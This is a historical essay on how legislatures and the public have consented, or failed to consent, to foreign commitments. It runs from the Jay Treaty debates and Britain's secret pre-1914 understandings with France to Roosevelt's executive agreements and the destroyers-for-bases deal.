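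The treaty reached Philadelphia, then the capital, in March 1795. Washington kept its terms secret until the Senate met in June. Senators defeated a motion to publish them, then approved the treaty by 20 votes to 10, exactly two-thirds. Their approval was conditional on Britain agreeing to change an article restricting American trade with the West Indies. A Virginia senator, Stevens Thomson Mason, gave the text to a newspaper, which printed it on July 1. Crowds burned Jay in effigy in many towns. Washington still ratified the treaty, and Britain accepted the change.

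Carrying out the Jay Treaty required money. One speaker quoted in *Treaty-Making Power*, a set of extracts from the House debates of 1796, put the sum at 90,000 dollars, plus an amount nobody could yet calculate for debts to British creditors. On March 24 the House asked Washington for Jay's instructions and correspondence, except any papers that were improper to disclose because of a continuing negotiation.

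Washington's *Message to the House of Representatives* (1796) refused the House's request for the treaty papers. He wrote that diplomacy needs secrecy even after a treaty is complete, because disclosing every offer and possible concession could damage later negotiations. He noted that the Senate had seen all the papers. He argued that the House could use them only in an impeachment, which its resolution did not mention, and that the treaty itself showed what legislation it required. He added that a treaty is valid without the House's assent, citing the Convention's vote against requiring a law to ratify treaties.

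In his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* of April 6, 1796, Madison conceded that the president could withhold papers that were unsafe to release, and said he would hardly have criticized a refusal on that ground alone. But he objected that Washington had also decided what information the House needed for its own work, which was for the House to judge. Madison denied that members were claiming a share in making every treaty, and said their claim covered only those that dealt with matters the Constitution had assigned to Congress, such as money and trade.

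On the appeal to the Convention, Madison replied that its plan had been a dead letter until the people, through their state conventions, gave it life. The private intentions of the drafters therefore had no special authority. (He had a personal interest in saying so, because he had taken a different view of the House's role at the Convention, and Washington, who had presided there, knew it.)

Most Federalists thought the House had to fund the treaty. Oliver Ellsworth, the new chief justice, advised that a treaty binds the nation and its representatives. Vice President John Adams took a middle position. He wrote to Abigail Adams on April 19 that he could not deny the House's right to ask for papers or criticize the treaty, but that the country had pledged its faith and members "ought to feel themselves bound" even if they disapproved.

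Madison had attacked this view in his *Speech in Congress on the Jay Treaty* on March 10. If the House must fund whatever the president and Senate promise, he argued, it has "no will of its own." The Constitution forbids Congress to fund an army for more than two years at a time, so that each newly elected House can reconsider. A treaty promising troops for four years would defeat that rule if the House had to fund the second two years. An alliance could even bring the country into a war, leaving Congress only to announce it.

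On April 29 Speaker Frederick Muhlenberg, whom Republicans had expected to support them, broke a tie in favor of carrying out the treaty. The next day a motion to describe the treaty as "highly objectionable" failed 49 to 50, and the House then voted 51 to 48 to put the treaty into effect. Muhlenberg was stabbed by his brother-in-law for his vote and lost his seat at the next election.

### When a vote of money counts as consent

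The founders had denied the House a vote on treaties, but its control of money gave it something close to one. The House tied on April 29 and could well have refused to fund the treaty. Voters told western members who had opposed the treaty that they wanted the money bill to pass, because it would fund forts on the frontier. The House, which was directly elected, debated the treaty in public for weeks, whereas the Senate had approved it while its terms were still secret.

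It is less clear what the 51 members agreed to. Some may have wanted the forts without approving of Jay's terms on trade, or feared the war with Britain that Federalists warned would follow rejection. Madison suggested more generally in his April speech that each body may approve a treaty mainly because an earlier one has done so. By the time the bill comes to the House, a refusal embarrasses the country in front of a foreign government, which is an example of what Hamilton called an "antecedent state of things."

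So a vote to fund a commitment is good evidence of consent when members could safely have refused, but weaker evidence when the promise has already made refusal risky. The evidence is also stronger if members know what they are funding. In 1796 they could judge the treaty's terms from its text, but without Jay's instructions they could not easily tell whether he had tried to get better terms.

James Wilson, a delegate to the Constitutional Convention, had told Pennsylvania's ratifying convention that when British ministers found that a treaty would need a new law, they told Parliament while they were still negotiating. He expected American presidents to do the same, and thought that the House's power over legislation would restrain them even though the House had no formal part in treaties. Consulting the legislature this early is a better form of consent than the House got in 1796, though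 the negotiator loses some secrecy.

### Arguments that apply outside the United States

Several of these arguments depend on the American Constitution, so they can't help a prime minister justify acting alone or a parliament object. Hamilton's contrast between Articles I and II and Washington's appeal to a vote at the Convention are two examples. Washington also defended the Senate's role as part of a compromise that protected the smaller states, which gives a country without states no reason to copy it.

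Madison's claim that treaties are laws reflects a general principle that nobody should make rules for citizens without authority to legislate. This principle is as sound in Britain as in the United States, but it covers only promises that change domestic law. Even in the United States, some treaties don't change domestic law until Congress passes a statute, and a promise to consult an ally before acting may never need one.

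Jay's argument for secret negotiation holds for any government that bargains with another. The case for excluding the larger, directly elected chamber has held up less well. Hamilton doubted that the House could keep secrets, but a senator leaked the treaty in 1795. Jefferson's *Manual*, a guide to parliamentary procedure that the House was still printing with its rules in 2019, includes a reply to the complaint about inconvenience: since the executive negotiates alone anyway, submitting articles on legislative subjects to the House is no more trouble than submitting them to the Senate.

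None of these men was describing a democracy in the present sense. Enslaved people and nearly all women had no vote, and Jay praised the Constitution for not letting voters choose the treaty-makers directly. The founders' practice is therefore weak evidence of what popular consent requires, and their arguments have to be judged on their merits.

On that basis, Hamilton's warning about a single magistrate is probably the most useful of the founders' arguments today. It doesn't rest on a particular constitutional clause, and it applies whether or not a promise is legally binding. A leader can trade away a country's interests for personal advantage in a treaty or in a private conversation, and no one else has to approve what the leader promises in private.

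## 1912–1924: secret commitments and the demand for parliamentary control

On November 22, 1912, the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, wrote to Paul Cambon, the French ambassador in London, about talks between the two countries' military and naval experts. The letter said that the talks committed neither government to help the other in a war, but that if either expected an unprovoked attack by a third power, the two would discuss whether to act together. Cambon replied in similar terms. The Cabinet had asked for the exchange and wanted it limited to an unofficial letter. Parliament learned of it on August 3, 1914, when Grey read his letter aloud in the House of Commons, a day before Britain went to war with Germany.

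The talks dated from 1906, when France and Germany were in dispute over Morocco. Grey explained their origin in the same speech, printed in Hansard (1914), the official record of parliamentary debates. The French had asked whether Britain would fight beside them. He replied that he could promise nothing unless public opinion supported it when the time came. The French pointed out that Britain would be unable to help at that point, even if it wanted to, unless the experts had already made plans. Grey accepted this argument and authorized the talks, on the understanding that they bound nobody. A general election was under way and the Cabinet could not meet, so he consulted the prime minister and two other ministers. The rest of the Cabinet found out "much later on."

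In December 1911 the prime minister, H. H. Asquith, told members of Parliament who asked that no secret engagement obliged Britain to give another power military or naval help (Hansard, 1911). In March 1913, four months after the letters, he answered that no obligation "not public and known to Parliament" compelled the country to join any war (Hansard, 1913). Both answers were accurate if the letters are taken literally. Commenting on a similar answer from earlier that month, The Spectator (1913) wrote that what Asquith had left out was much more important.

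### How a non-binding letter came to bind

The two navies' deployments mattered more than Grey's letter. By 1912 France was concentrating its fleet in the Mediterranean, while Britain kept its main strength in the North Sea. Grey's letter denied that these positions rested on any engagement to cooperate in war. But France had left its northern and western coasts without a fleet because, as Grey later put it, friendship with Britain had given it a sense of security, and British ministers knowingly let this continue.

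By the summer of 1914, Britain had told France for years that it was not committed to fight. Yet the two countries' military staffs had planned together, and Britain had watched France concentrate its fleet in the Mediterranean, leaving its northern coast exposed. Although Britain had signed no promise to defend France, France would have had a fair complaint if Britain had stood aside when war came.

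On August 2, before Parliament had heard any of this, Grey gave Cambon a written assurance that, subject to Parliament's support, the British fleet would protect the French coasts and shipping if the German fleet came to attack them. The next day he told members that they were free to decide, and that every man should "look into his own heart, and his own feelings" to judge how far friendship with France created an obligation. He then described the French coasts as "absolutely undefended" and said that Britain could not stand by while a foreign fleet bombarded them.

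Later in the speech Grey said Britain could not declare itself unconditionally neutral, partly because of the commitment to France that he had just read out. That commitment depended on Parliament's approval, yet within a day it had become a reason why Parliament could not choose neutrality.

Members had little chance to object. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, replied that no friendship between nations could justify one going to war for another, and that statesmen always appealed to honor. But there was no motion before the House, and the Speaker suspended the sitting while a member shouted, "Something more behind our backs!" Critics spoke that evening without a vote on the war. Grey had also left out the last sentence of his letter, on how the governments would use the general staffs' plans, perhaps because a member interrupted to ask the letter's date. Grey confirmed in Hansard (1915)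 that the diplomatic papers reached members on the night of August 5. On August 6 the Commons voted £100 million for a war already two days old. As with the money for the Jay Treaty, refusing by then would have had serious consequences, so the vote is poor evidence that members had accepted the earlier understandings.

The record does not show that the letters took Britain to war. Grey's case for intervention relied heavily on Belgium, whose neutrality Britain had guaranteed in a public treaty of 1839, and on the danger of one power dominating western Europe. He also mentioned a German offer not to attack the northern French coast if Britain stayed neutral. The offer would have met much of the worry about the undefended coasts, but Grey called it "far too narrow," so he plainly had larger reasons for intervening. The leader of the Opposition promised his party's support, and a fully informed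 Commons might well have voted for war anyway.

Parliament lost the chance to choose earlier. In 1912 it could have told France not to rely on British help, or it could have approved a public alliance that Germany would have had to take into account. Austen Chamberlain, a Conservative who supported the war, said in 1922 that nothing on paper had bound Britain, but that "in honour it was bound as it had never been bound before." He asked whether the Commons had been free to decide, and thought that a public engagement would probably have prevented the war. The speech appears in Hansard (1925) because a Labour opponent read it to the House when Chamberlain was foreign secretary.

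### The secret treaties and the Union of Democratic Control

MacDonald, Charles Trevelyan, Arthur Ponsonby and the journalist E. D. Morel helped found the Union of Democratic Control, a pressure group set up in the first weeks of the war. An appendix to *The Labour Party and the Politics of War and Peace, 1900–1924* (2009) reprints its four demands of September 1914. One was that no "Treaty, Arrangement, or Undertaking" should be made in Britain's name without Parliament's sanction. This wording covered promises that were not treaties, so it would have applied to Grey's letter. Another was that no province should change hands without a plebiscite or some other form of popular consent.

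Unlike the Grey–Cambon letters, the secret agreements made during the war were definite written bargains. In the spring of 1915 Britain and France agreed that Russia could take Constantinople and the straits beside it. In April the Treaty of London promised Italy the South Tyrol, Trieste and part of Dalmatia if it entered the war within a month. The Sykes–Picot agreement of 1916 divided much of the Ottoman Empire's Arab territory between Britain and France. These agreements committed soldiers to aims that neither the soldiers nor their elected representatives knew about. In November 1917 the Bolsheviks, who had just taken power in Russia, began publishing the texts from the tsarist archives.

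Governments had a reason to hide the Treaty of London at first, since announcing it would have warned Austria-Hungary that Italy was about to attack. That reason no longer applied once Italy declared war in May 1915, but the terms stayed secret for another two and a half years. Governments may also have feared that publication would upset their other allies or strengthen the enemy's will to fight. Those fears were reasonable, but they also gave ministers a convenient way to avoid asking whether voters would keep fighting to give Dalmatia to Italy.

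Publication helped the Union's campaign, as Archives Hub's *Additional publications not contained within the main UDC archive* notes, and so did President Woodrow Wilson. On January 8, 1918, Wilson made "open covenants of peace, openly arrived at" the first of his Fourteen Points for a settlement. The phrase promises both public treaties and public negotiations, but by June, according to a cable report in the Dominion's *Secret Diplomacy* (1918), Wilson had told the Senate that negotiations should proceed without undue publicity and that governments should publish the completed treaties. The Senate meanwhile rejected a proposal to discuss treaties in public. At the Paris peace conference of 1919, Wilson and the other main leaders settled most of the hard questions in private.

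British ministers resisted even the narrower demand. When a member asked in January 1918 about submitting important treaties to Parliament, Foreign Secretary Arthur Balfour called it "a very grave constitutional change" that he could not deal with at question time, according to Hansard (1918). The encyclopedia 1914-1918-online records that the authorities investigated the Union for German funding and found none, that Morel spent six months in prison, and that the Union's members of Parliament lost their seats in the 1918 election. People who wanted the public to control foreign policy could hardly ignore that defeat, though an election held weeks after victory was a poor test of voters' views on secret diplomacy.

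### Registration in Geneva and the Ponsonby undertaking

The League of Nations, founded after the war, tried to end secret treaties through international law. Article 18 of its Covenant required members to register every new "treaty or international engagement" with the League's secretariat, which would publish it as soon as possible. No engagement would be binding until it was registered, so a government that kept a treaty secret risked being unable to enforce it.

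Article 18 gave legislatures no vote and applied only after governments had agreed. It also suited formal texts better than understandings like Grey's, which were carefully worded to rule out any engagement. Spoken understandings between leaders, including later ones about AI, are even harder to register. Even formal texts could go unpublished. Ponsonby complained in 1925 that France and Belgium had registered their military convention but had not published it.

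In January 1924 MacDonald became Britain's first Labour prime minister, and Trevelyan, Ponsonby and twelve other members of the Union joined his government. In February Morel, now a backbencher, pressed MacDonald to bar any understanding with military obligations, "verbal or written," and any joint war preparations, unless Parliament approved (Hansard, 1924). The government did less than he asked. On April 1 Ponsonby, the junior foreign minister, announced a new practice while introducing a bill to carry out a peace treaty with Turkey (Hansard, 1924).

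Ponsonby promised that the government would lay any signed treaty that needed ratification before both houses for 21 days before ratifying it. If the Opposition or any other party formally asked for a debate, the government would find time for one. He also promised to disclose "all agreements, commitments, and understandings" that could oblige the country to act in a particular way, even where no signed document existed. He said that the country should not find itself under an "obligation of honour" that Parliament knew nothing about. Britain had been in roughly that position in August 1914.

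Ponsonby did not promise the House a vote. He thought resolutions approving every treaty would waste its time, and that "the absence of disapproval may be accepted as sanction." The Conservative who replied took him to mean that the government would not sign any important agreement, including one on Russian debts, without the House's approval. When MacDonald shook his head, the Conservative asked, "If the House is not to give its previous approval ..."

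One answer is that members who can read a treaty can at least organize against it. Labour governed without a majority in 1924, so the other parties had the votes to defeat the government, and their silence would have been some evidence of consent. Under a government with a large majority, silence may only mean that opponents know they will lose. Ponsonby's rule was therefore much better at ensuring that Parliament saw treaties than at securing its consent to them.

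He also relied on custom rather than a statute, because he thought British constitutional customs last longer than acts of Parliament. The custom lasted less than a year, as the Conservatives won the election that autumn and in December Chamberlain, as foreign secretary, said that the new government did not consider itself bound. Labour restored the practice in 1929 for treaties requiring ratification (Hansard, 1929). Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin kept it in 1935, with exceptions for urgent treaties and for times when Parliament was not sitting (Hansard, 1935). A statute gave the 21-day rule legal force in 2010.

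The promise about other commitments did not outlast the government that made it. Selwyn Lloyd, then foreign secretary, said in Hansard (1957) that, on the advice he had received, no later government had applied Ponsonby's declaration to anything except treaties subject to ratification. The promise that lapsed would have covered Grey's letter, but the part of the undertaking that survived would not, because the letter needed no ratification.

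### The diplomats' reply

In March 1925 Trevelyan asked the Commons to resolve that the government should make no treaty or understanding involving national obligations without Parliament's consent. His motion would also have outlawed joint preparations for war unless they followed from an arrangement Parliament had approved. Speakers in the debate, recorded in Hansard, raised most of the practical objections to parliamentary control.

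Ronald McNeill, who had taken Ponsonby's place at the Foreign Office, first argued that there were too many agreements for the House to debate them all and still do anything else. Britain had made 59 treaties, conventions and formal exchanges of notes in the 1923 session and 38 in the 1924 session. A recent session had also produced 106 lesser arrangements, including one for exchanging hotel waiters with Switzerland. A supporter of the motion replied that members would debate only the few that concerned war and peace. That is probably right, but members would need a list of the agreements to choose from.

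McNeill had a better argument, which was that the country really commits itself when it signs a treaty, and that the more important the treaty, the less control the House has afterwards. Nobody in the Commons had mastered the 500 or so clauses of the Treaty of Versailles before approving it. Sir Geoffrey Butler, a Conservative, added that by the time members see a text, diplomats have built a delicate compromise that one amendment can wreck. Both men described the problem accurately, but it is at least as good a reason to consult Parliament earlier as not to consult it. Ponsonby said he might one day favor consultation before signature, but had not yet got that far.

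J. A. R. Marriott, another Conservative, disputed that more openness would have prevented the war. He believed that a public British threat to fight might have deterred Germany, but that only an alliance could have backed such a threat, and the Commons of 1910 would never have approved one. On his account, the need for Parliament's consent had already stopped ministers from making the promise that might have kept the peace, and Trevelyan wanted to extend that requirement.

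Marriott may have been right about the Commons of 1910. If so, ministers let France rely on British help while believing Parliament would have refused to promise it. His argument does not support secrecy either, because a government cannot deter an enemy with a promise the enemy does not know about. At most, it supports letting the executive make public alliances without a vote, which neither Grey nor Marriott proposed.

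The other main reply was that negotiation needs confidentiality. A former diplomat, in his first Commons speech, said that nobody could conduct delicate talks while reporting every interview and telegram to the House. He added that a committee of 40 or 50 members sworn to secrecy would only divide Parliament into informed and uninformed members. The reformers had already conceded much of this. Butler read out a passage in which Ponsonby compared the foreign secretary to a card player. Ponsonby wrote that reformers had never asked him to show his hand, but they wanted to know what game he was playing, since the stakes were "the nation's honour, and the people's lives." Butler admired the passage and drew from it a distinction between controlling policy and controlling negotiation. The diplomat Harold Nicolson later built his book *Diplomacy* (1939) around much the same distinction.

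Military plans are a harder case because some details must stay secret, such as the port where an army will land and the date when it will sail. McNeill said that arrangments for military cooperation "must either be secret or futile," but Britain can disclose whether it has promised to send an army, and in what circumstances, without making the arrangements futile. NATO's members, for example, publish their promise of mutual defense and keep their war plans secret.

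Either government can walk away from secret talks and lose only time. The talks become a secret commitment once one government changes its position in reliance on the other, and the other knowingly lets it. A useful test is what the relying government would suffer if the promise turned out to be worthless. In 1906 France would have suffered fairly little, because the experts had only begun to compare plans. Once the French fleet had gone to the Mediterranean, France would have been left with an undefended coastline. At that point British ministers needed to tell Parliament, whatever their letter said about freedom of action. The test is imprecise, since reliance builds up gradually and governments can exaggerate their own, but it does not depend on whether anyone has used the word "binding."

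The House rejected the wording of Trevelyan's motion by 255 votes to 133. It then ran out of time to vote on Marriott's alternative, which would have declared that existing procedure already gave Parliament adequate control.

### Whether the public can judge foreign policy

The former diplomat had also said that foreign affairs must be in the hands of the few. The next speaker answered that "the few do not pay and do not suffer." Immanuel Kant had made the same argument in *Perpetual Peace* (1795). Kant wrote that if citizens must consent to a war, they will hesitate, because they will have to fight it, pay for it, repair the damage and carry the debt. A ruler who treats the state as his own property gives up none of his banquets or hunting parties and can start a war for trivial reasons. Kant also held that a policy affecting other people's rights is unjust if it could succeed only by staying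 secret.

Kant favoured representative government over direct democracy and did not think everyone should vote. In Britain in 1914, all women and roughly two-fifths of men could not vote in parliamentary elections, so even a Commons vote on the understanding with France would have left out many of the people who would soon bear its consequences.

Alexis de Tocqueville, the French author of *Democracy in America* (1835), thought that democracies were weakest in foreign policy because it calls for secrecy, patience and persistence in a fixed plan, and a democratic people had little of any of these. One of his examples was George Washington's neutrality policy of 1793, which Washington maintained although popular feeling strongly favored France. The American journalist Walter Lippmann, who had helped prepare the Fourteen Points, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) that the world is too large and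 distant for people to know directly, so they respond to pictures in their heads, assembled from scraps of news and stereotypes. By 1955 he was writing that public opinion had been destructively wrong at critical moments, too pacifist before wars and too vengeful after them.

Early polling seemed to support Lippmann. In *The American People and Foreign Policy* (1950), the political scientist Gabriel Almond described most Americans' views of foreign affairs as shifting moods. He based this partly on sharp swings in the share of people who named a foreign issue as the country's most important problem. Later scholars summed up the "Almond–Lippmann consensus" as the view that public opinion on foreign policy is volatile, lacks coherent structure, and has little effect on what governments do.

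William Caspary pointed out in 1970 that Almond's evidence measured attention. A person who worries about Korea one year and unemployment the next may not have changed her mind about Korea. Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro then tested volatility more directly in *The Rational Public* (1992). They collected 1,128 policy questions that American pollsters had asked in identical words at least twice between the 1930s and 1990, and counted a change of about six percentage points or more as significant. Opinion did not change significantly on 51 percent of the 425 foreign-policy questions, compared with 63 percent of the 703 domestic ones. When views on foreign policy did change, they changed faster than views on domestic policy, but usually in response to events such as wars and crises, and in directions that made sense given what the public had heard.

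In his 1992 review of the research, Ole Holsti came to similar conclusions on all three claims, while accepting that most people know few facts about foreign affairs. In a 1964 survey, only 58 percent of Americans knew that their country belonged to NATO. People can still hold steady general views, for example on whether to defend an ally, and apply them to new cases.

In *War, Presidents and Public Opinion* (1973), John Mueller found that American support for both the Korean and Vietnam wars fell by about 15 percentage points each time total American casualties rose tenfold. Citizens did weigh the cost, as Kant predicted, but they began with high support and turned against each war only as casualties mounted, too late to prevent it.

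This research counters the claim that the public is too fickle to consult. It does not establish that voters could judge a naval agreement clause by clause, and nearly all of it concerns one country. Stable totals may also hide much guessing by individuals, because random errors cancel out when pollsters add up the answers, and the informed minority then moves the result. Errors do not cancel out when a government has given everybody the same false information, a danger that Page and Shapiro took seriously. In August 1964 the Johnson administration reported a second North Vietnamese attack on American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin. The attack almost certainly never happened, but large majorities backed the air strikes that followed.

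## 1933–1975: American presidents commit the country without the Senate

British reformers of the 1920s wanted a vote on treaties, which American senators already had. The Senate used that power in 1919 and 1920 to keep the United States out of the Treaty of Versailles and the League of Nations. On the last attempt, 49 senators voted for the treaty and 35 against, leaving it seven votes short of the required two-thirds.

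Presidents could also make executive agreements, a practice nearly as old as the Constitution. The ALI Adviser traces the first to 1792, when Congress authorized the postmaster general to arrange mail deliveries with other countries and he apparently did so with Britain, for Canada. In 1813 President Madison agreed with Britain on how to treat and exchange prisoners of war. Most early agreements dealt with minor or temporary business. Franklin Roosevelt, who became president in 1933, used them for much larger matters, and the Supreme Court supported him.

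### The Litvinov assignment

The United States had refused to recognize the Soviet government since the 1917 revolution, partly because the Soviets had seized American property and repudiated Russia's debts. On November 16, 1933, Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov, the Soviet commissar for foreign affairs, ended that policy with a set of letters, printed as *Communications between the President Franklin D. Roosevelt and Maxim Litvinov* (1933). The two governments agreed to exchange ambassadors. Litvinov promised that Moscow would not sponsor propaganda or armed groups against the United States, and that Americans living in the Soviet Union could worship freely.

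In another letter, now called the Litvinov assignment, the Soviet government gave the United States the right to collect money that Americans owed the Soviets. This included the American bank deposits of Russian companies that the Soviets had nationalized. In return, the Soviet government asked only that Washington report how much it collected. The debts and claims between the two countries remained unsettled, and in a *Joint Statement by President Roosevelt and the Soviet Commissar for Foreign Affairs* (1933), the two men said only that they hoped for a speedy solution.

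Roosevelt did not ask the Senate to consent to any of this. His authority to recognize the Soviet government was strong, since the Constitution has the president receive ambassadors and Congress had long left recognition to presidents. His authority to accept the assignment was more doubtful because the assignment affected who owned money in New York.

### Curtiss-Wright and the "sole organ"

Before the Supreme Court ruled on the Litvinov money, it decided a case about the president's power to ban arms sales. In 1934 Congress passed a resolution that let the president ban arms sales to Bolivia and Paraguay, which were at war, if he found that a ban might help restore peace. Roosevelt imposed one the same day. Prosecutors later charged the Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation with conspiring to sell fifteen machine guns to Bolivia. The company argued that Congress had unlawfully handed its lawmaking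 power to the president. The historian Charles Lofgren notes in *Curtiss-Wright Export Corporation, United States v. 299 U.S. 304 (1936)* that two recent rulings against New Deal legislation strengthened this defense.

In *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the resolution by seven votes to one, ruling that Congress may give the president more discretion over foreign affairs than might be lawful in domestic matters. That was enough to settle the case, but Justice George Sutherland also wrote that power over foreign affairs had passed directly from the British Crown to the American union in 1776, so the federal government would have it even if the Constitution had never mentioned it. He called the president "the sole organ of the federal government in the field of international relations" and said the president's power in that role does not require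 an act of Congress.

Lawyers call such a remark dictum because the court did not need it to reach its decision. Roosevelt had acted under a statute, so the court did not have to decide what he could do without one. The Supreme Court itself made this point in a 2015 case about passports.

Historians have criticized Sutherland's account of 1776, including David Levitan in 1946 and Lofgren, at length, in 1973. Under the Articles of Confederation, each state kept its sovereignty except for the powers it expressly gave Congress. Those included war and treaty-making, which the states would not have needed to grant if Congress had inherited them from the king. The Articles also required nine of the thirteen states to agree to a treaty. Even if Sutherland was right that these powers passed from the king, they passed to Congress, because the country had no president until 1789.

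Sutherland took the phrase "sole organ" from a speech that John Marshall, the future chief justice, made in the House of Representatives in 1800. Marshall was defending President John Adams for handing over, as the Jay Treaty required, a sailor whom Britain wanted to try for murder. Marshall argued that the president communicates with foreign governments and carries out the country's obligations to them, but not that the president could create those obligations alone. Sutherland was also wrong to write that the House had recognized the wisdom of Washington's refusal to release the Jay Treaty papers. In April 1796 the House voted 57 to 35 to reaffirm its right to ask for such papers without explaining why.

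Presidents' lawyers used the opinion despite these mistakes. Teaching American History's *United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Co* describes the opinion and Hamilton's 1793 defense of the Neutrality Proclamation as favorite citations of those who support presidential control over war and peace.

### Belmont and Pink

Before 1918 a Russian company, the Petrograd Metal Works, deposited money with August Belmont, a private banker in New York. The Soviet government nationalized the company and its assets, and in 1933 it assigned the deposit to the United States. Belmont had died by then, and his executors refused to pay. The lower courts dismissed the U.S. government's suit, holding that enforcing a foreign confiscation would violate New York's public policy.

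The U.S. Supreme Court reversed them in *United States v. Belmont* (1937). Sutherland, writing again for the majority, held that recognition, the assignment and the related letters were parts of one agreement, that the president could make it without the Senate's consent, and that it overrode New York's policy. The Court decided only that the government had a valid claim against the executors, and left open whether anyone else had a better claim to the money.

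Sutherland cited postal conventions and a tariff agreement among earlier compacts that had not needed Senate approval. They were poor precedents for a president acting alone, because Congress had authorized postal agreements since 1792 and the tariff agreement rested on an 1897 statute. Justice Harlan Stone agreed that the executors had to pay, since they owed the money to somebody, but he saw no need to decide whether the president's agreement had the same effect as a treaty.

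That question came up again in *United States v. Pink* (1942), which concerned the New York assets of the First Russian Insurance Company. The company's New York branch had paid the creditors it had dealt with, and a state court had ordered the rest paid to foreign creditors. The Supreme Court gave the money to the United States. Justice William O. Douglas reasoned that the president's power to recognize a government includes the power to settle disputes that stand in the way of recognition. He called this "a modest implied power" and wrote that agreements such as the Litvinov assignment have "a similar dignity" to treaties. Stone dissented because he found nothing in the letters showing that either government meant to override New York's law.

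*Pink* therefore established that a sole executive agreement settling claims as part of recognition can override state law. It did not decide whether such an agreement can override an act of Congress, because no act of Congress conflicted with this one. In 1939 Congress had authorized a commissioner to decide which Americans had valid claims on the money, and Douglas took this as tacit approval.

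Much of the reasoning in both cases is about the states. Sutherland wrote that in foreign relations "the State of New York does not exist." It makes sense that one state should not be able to obstruct national policy, but that is a reason for national control, not for control by one person, since Congress could have passed a law. After *Pink*, a president's letter could change who owned property in New York without a vote in either house, which is the kind of executive lawmaking Madison had warned against in 1793. The ruling caused little public protest because the people who lost money were foreign creditors, who had no vote in American elections.

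### Fifty destroyers for eight bases

On May 15, 1940, with France collapsing, Prime Minister Winston Churchill asked Roosevelt to lend Britain 40 or 50 old destroyers. The United States was neutral. Roosevelt answered the next day that he could not lend them without "the specific authorization of Congress," and that he doubted it was wise to ask for that then.

A 1917 statute already made it unlawful to send a warship to a country at war while the United States was neutral, and in 1940 Congress made the transfer harder still. In June, after learning of plans to send Britain some small torpedo boats, it barred the transfer of military equipment unless the head of the army or navy certified that the equipment was "not essential" to the country's defense. In July it added that the navy could dispose of ships only as existing law allowed. *Attorney General Robert Jackson's Brief Encounter with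 the Notion of Preclusive Presidential Power* (Casto 2010) concludes that Congress passed both measures specifically to prevent such transfers. When Roosevelt's cabinet met on August 2, everyone present agreed that Britain should have the ships and that the transfer would require legislation.

Roosevelt looked for Senate votes for the destroyers-for-bases trade. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 1940 Destroyers-for-Bases Deal and the Expansion of Presidential Power*, he took Senator David Walsh, the Democrat behind the June law, on a three-day cruise but failed to persuade him. Wendell Willkie, the Republican candidate for president, did not oppose a trade but would not endorse it publicly. Charles McNary, the Republican leader in the Senate, said he could not vote for a bill but would not object if Roosevelt found a way to proceed without one.

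On August 11 the *New York Times* published a letter in which four lawyers from outside the administration's inner circle, including Dean Acheson, a future secretary of state, argued that existing statutes permitted the transfer. Two days later Attorney General Robert Jackson told Roosevelt that he could probably go ahead, and Roosevelt made Churchill a tentative offer.

In notes exchanged on September 2, Britain granted the United States 99-year leases for bases in the Bahamas, Jamaica, St. Lucia, Trinidad, Antigua and British Guiana in return for fifty destroyers. It gave similar rights in Newfoundland and Bermuda as a gift. Pious (2012), in *Franklin D. Roosevelt and the Destroyer Deal*, explains that the split suited both leaders because Churchill wanted to tell Parliament about gifts between friends and Roosevelt wanted to tell Americans about a good bargain. Neither leader asked the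 people of the islands before leasing their land. On September 3, Roosevelt sent Congress the notes and Jackson's opinion "for the information of the Congress" but did not ask members to approve anything (*Message of President Roosevelt to the Congress*, 1940).

### Jackson's opinion

In *Acquisition of Naval and Air Bases in Exchange for Over-Age Destroyers*, Jackson (1940) had to show that the president could accept the bases without a treaty and transfer the ships despite the statutes.

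On the bases, Jackson cited the president's duties as commander in chief and quoted *Curtiss-Wright*, but added that the president's power over foreign relations "is not unlimited." He wrote that presidents customarily submit an agreement to the Senate if it would oblige Congress to use its own powers later. He argued that this one would not, because it gave the United States an opportunity to build bases and Congress remained free to spend nothing on them. Pious considers this disingenuous, since the deal involved continuing British obligations and joint use of facilities, and helped begin an alliance. Jackson's argument was stronger on the written terms, which required little more of the United States than handing over the ships.

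Giving away the ships was harder to justify. Jackson relied on an 1883 law about selling unfit naval vessels, which allowed exceptions if the president ordered them in writing. He thought the head of the navy could certify that the destroyers were not essential, because the bases would add more to the country's defense than the ships did. He read the 1917 statute as covering only ships built or armed in order to send them to a country at war. On this reading, the president could send the old destroyers, which dated from the First World War era, but not the new torpedo boats.

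Casto calls Jackson's use of the 1883 law "at best, dubious." Every lawyer who had considered the question, including Jackson, had thought the law required a declaration that the ships were unfit for service, until the navy's chief refused to make one. Edward Corwin, a leading constitutional scholar, wrote that "no such dangerous opinion was ever before penned by an Attorney General." Jackson later conceded that there was a respectable argument against his conclusion.

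Jackson might have avoided these problems by claiming that Congress could not limit the president at all. A draft of the opinion mentioned that many authorities held this view, but Jackson removed the passage. Casto does not know why, though Jackson's later writing shows a deep mistrust of such claims.

In 1952, Jackson, by then a Supreme Court justice, drew on this experience when the Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized an action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the action goes against Congress's will. In 1940, Congress had been silent on taking the bases, and it had either authorized or forbidden giving away the destroyers, depending on whether Jackson had read the statutes correctly.

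### Was the exchange for the public good?

Many people who disliked the method approved of the result. Willkie predicted that the country would approve, but regretted that Roosevelt had not asked Congress or allowed public discussion. The historian Arthur Schlesinger Jr. later defended Roosevelt because he had consulted his cabinet, leaders of both parties and the press. Opponents in Congress never had the votes to overturn the deal, and within months Congress voted money to fortify the bases. Unlike Grey's understanding with France, this commitment became public the day after the governments made it.

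If Jackson was wrong about the law, Roosevelt needed Locke's defense of prerogative, that the deal served the public good. He had a strong case. If Germany had defeated Britain, it might have dominated Europe and threatened the Americas. Voters also reelected him two months later, but the election is weak evidence that they approved of the deal because Willkie favored helping Britain too.

The deal fits Locke's reasons for prerogative less well, because Congress was in session all that summer and had legislated against the transfer weeks earlier. Roosevelt's best argument was therefore that Congress would take too long. He wrote to King George VI that if he had gone to Congress first, the subject would "still be in the tender care of the Committees." That was plausible, and nobody in August 1940 could rule out an invasion in September. But few of the destroyers were ready for service before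 the end of the year, so the main immediate benefit was to British morale.

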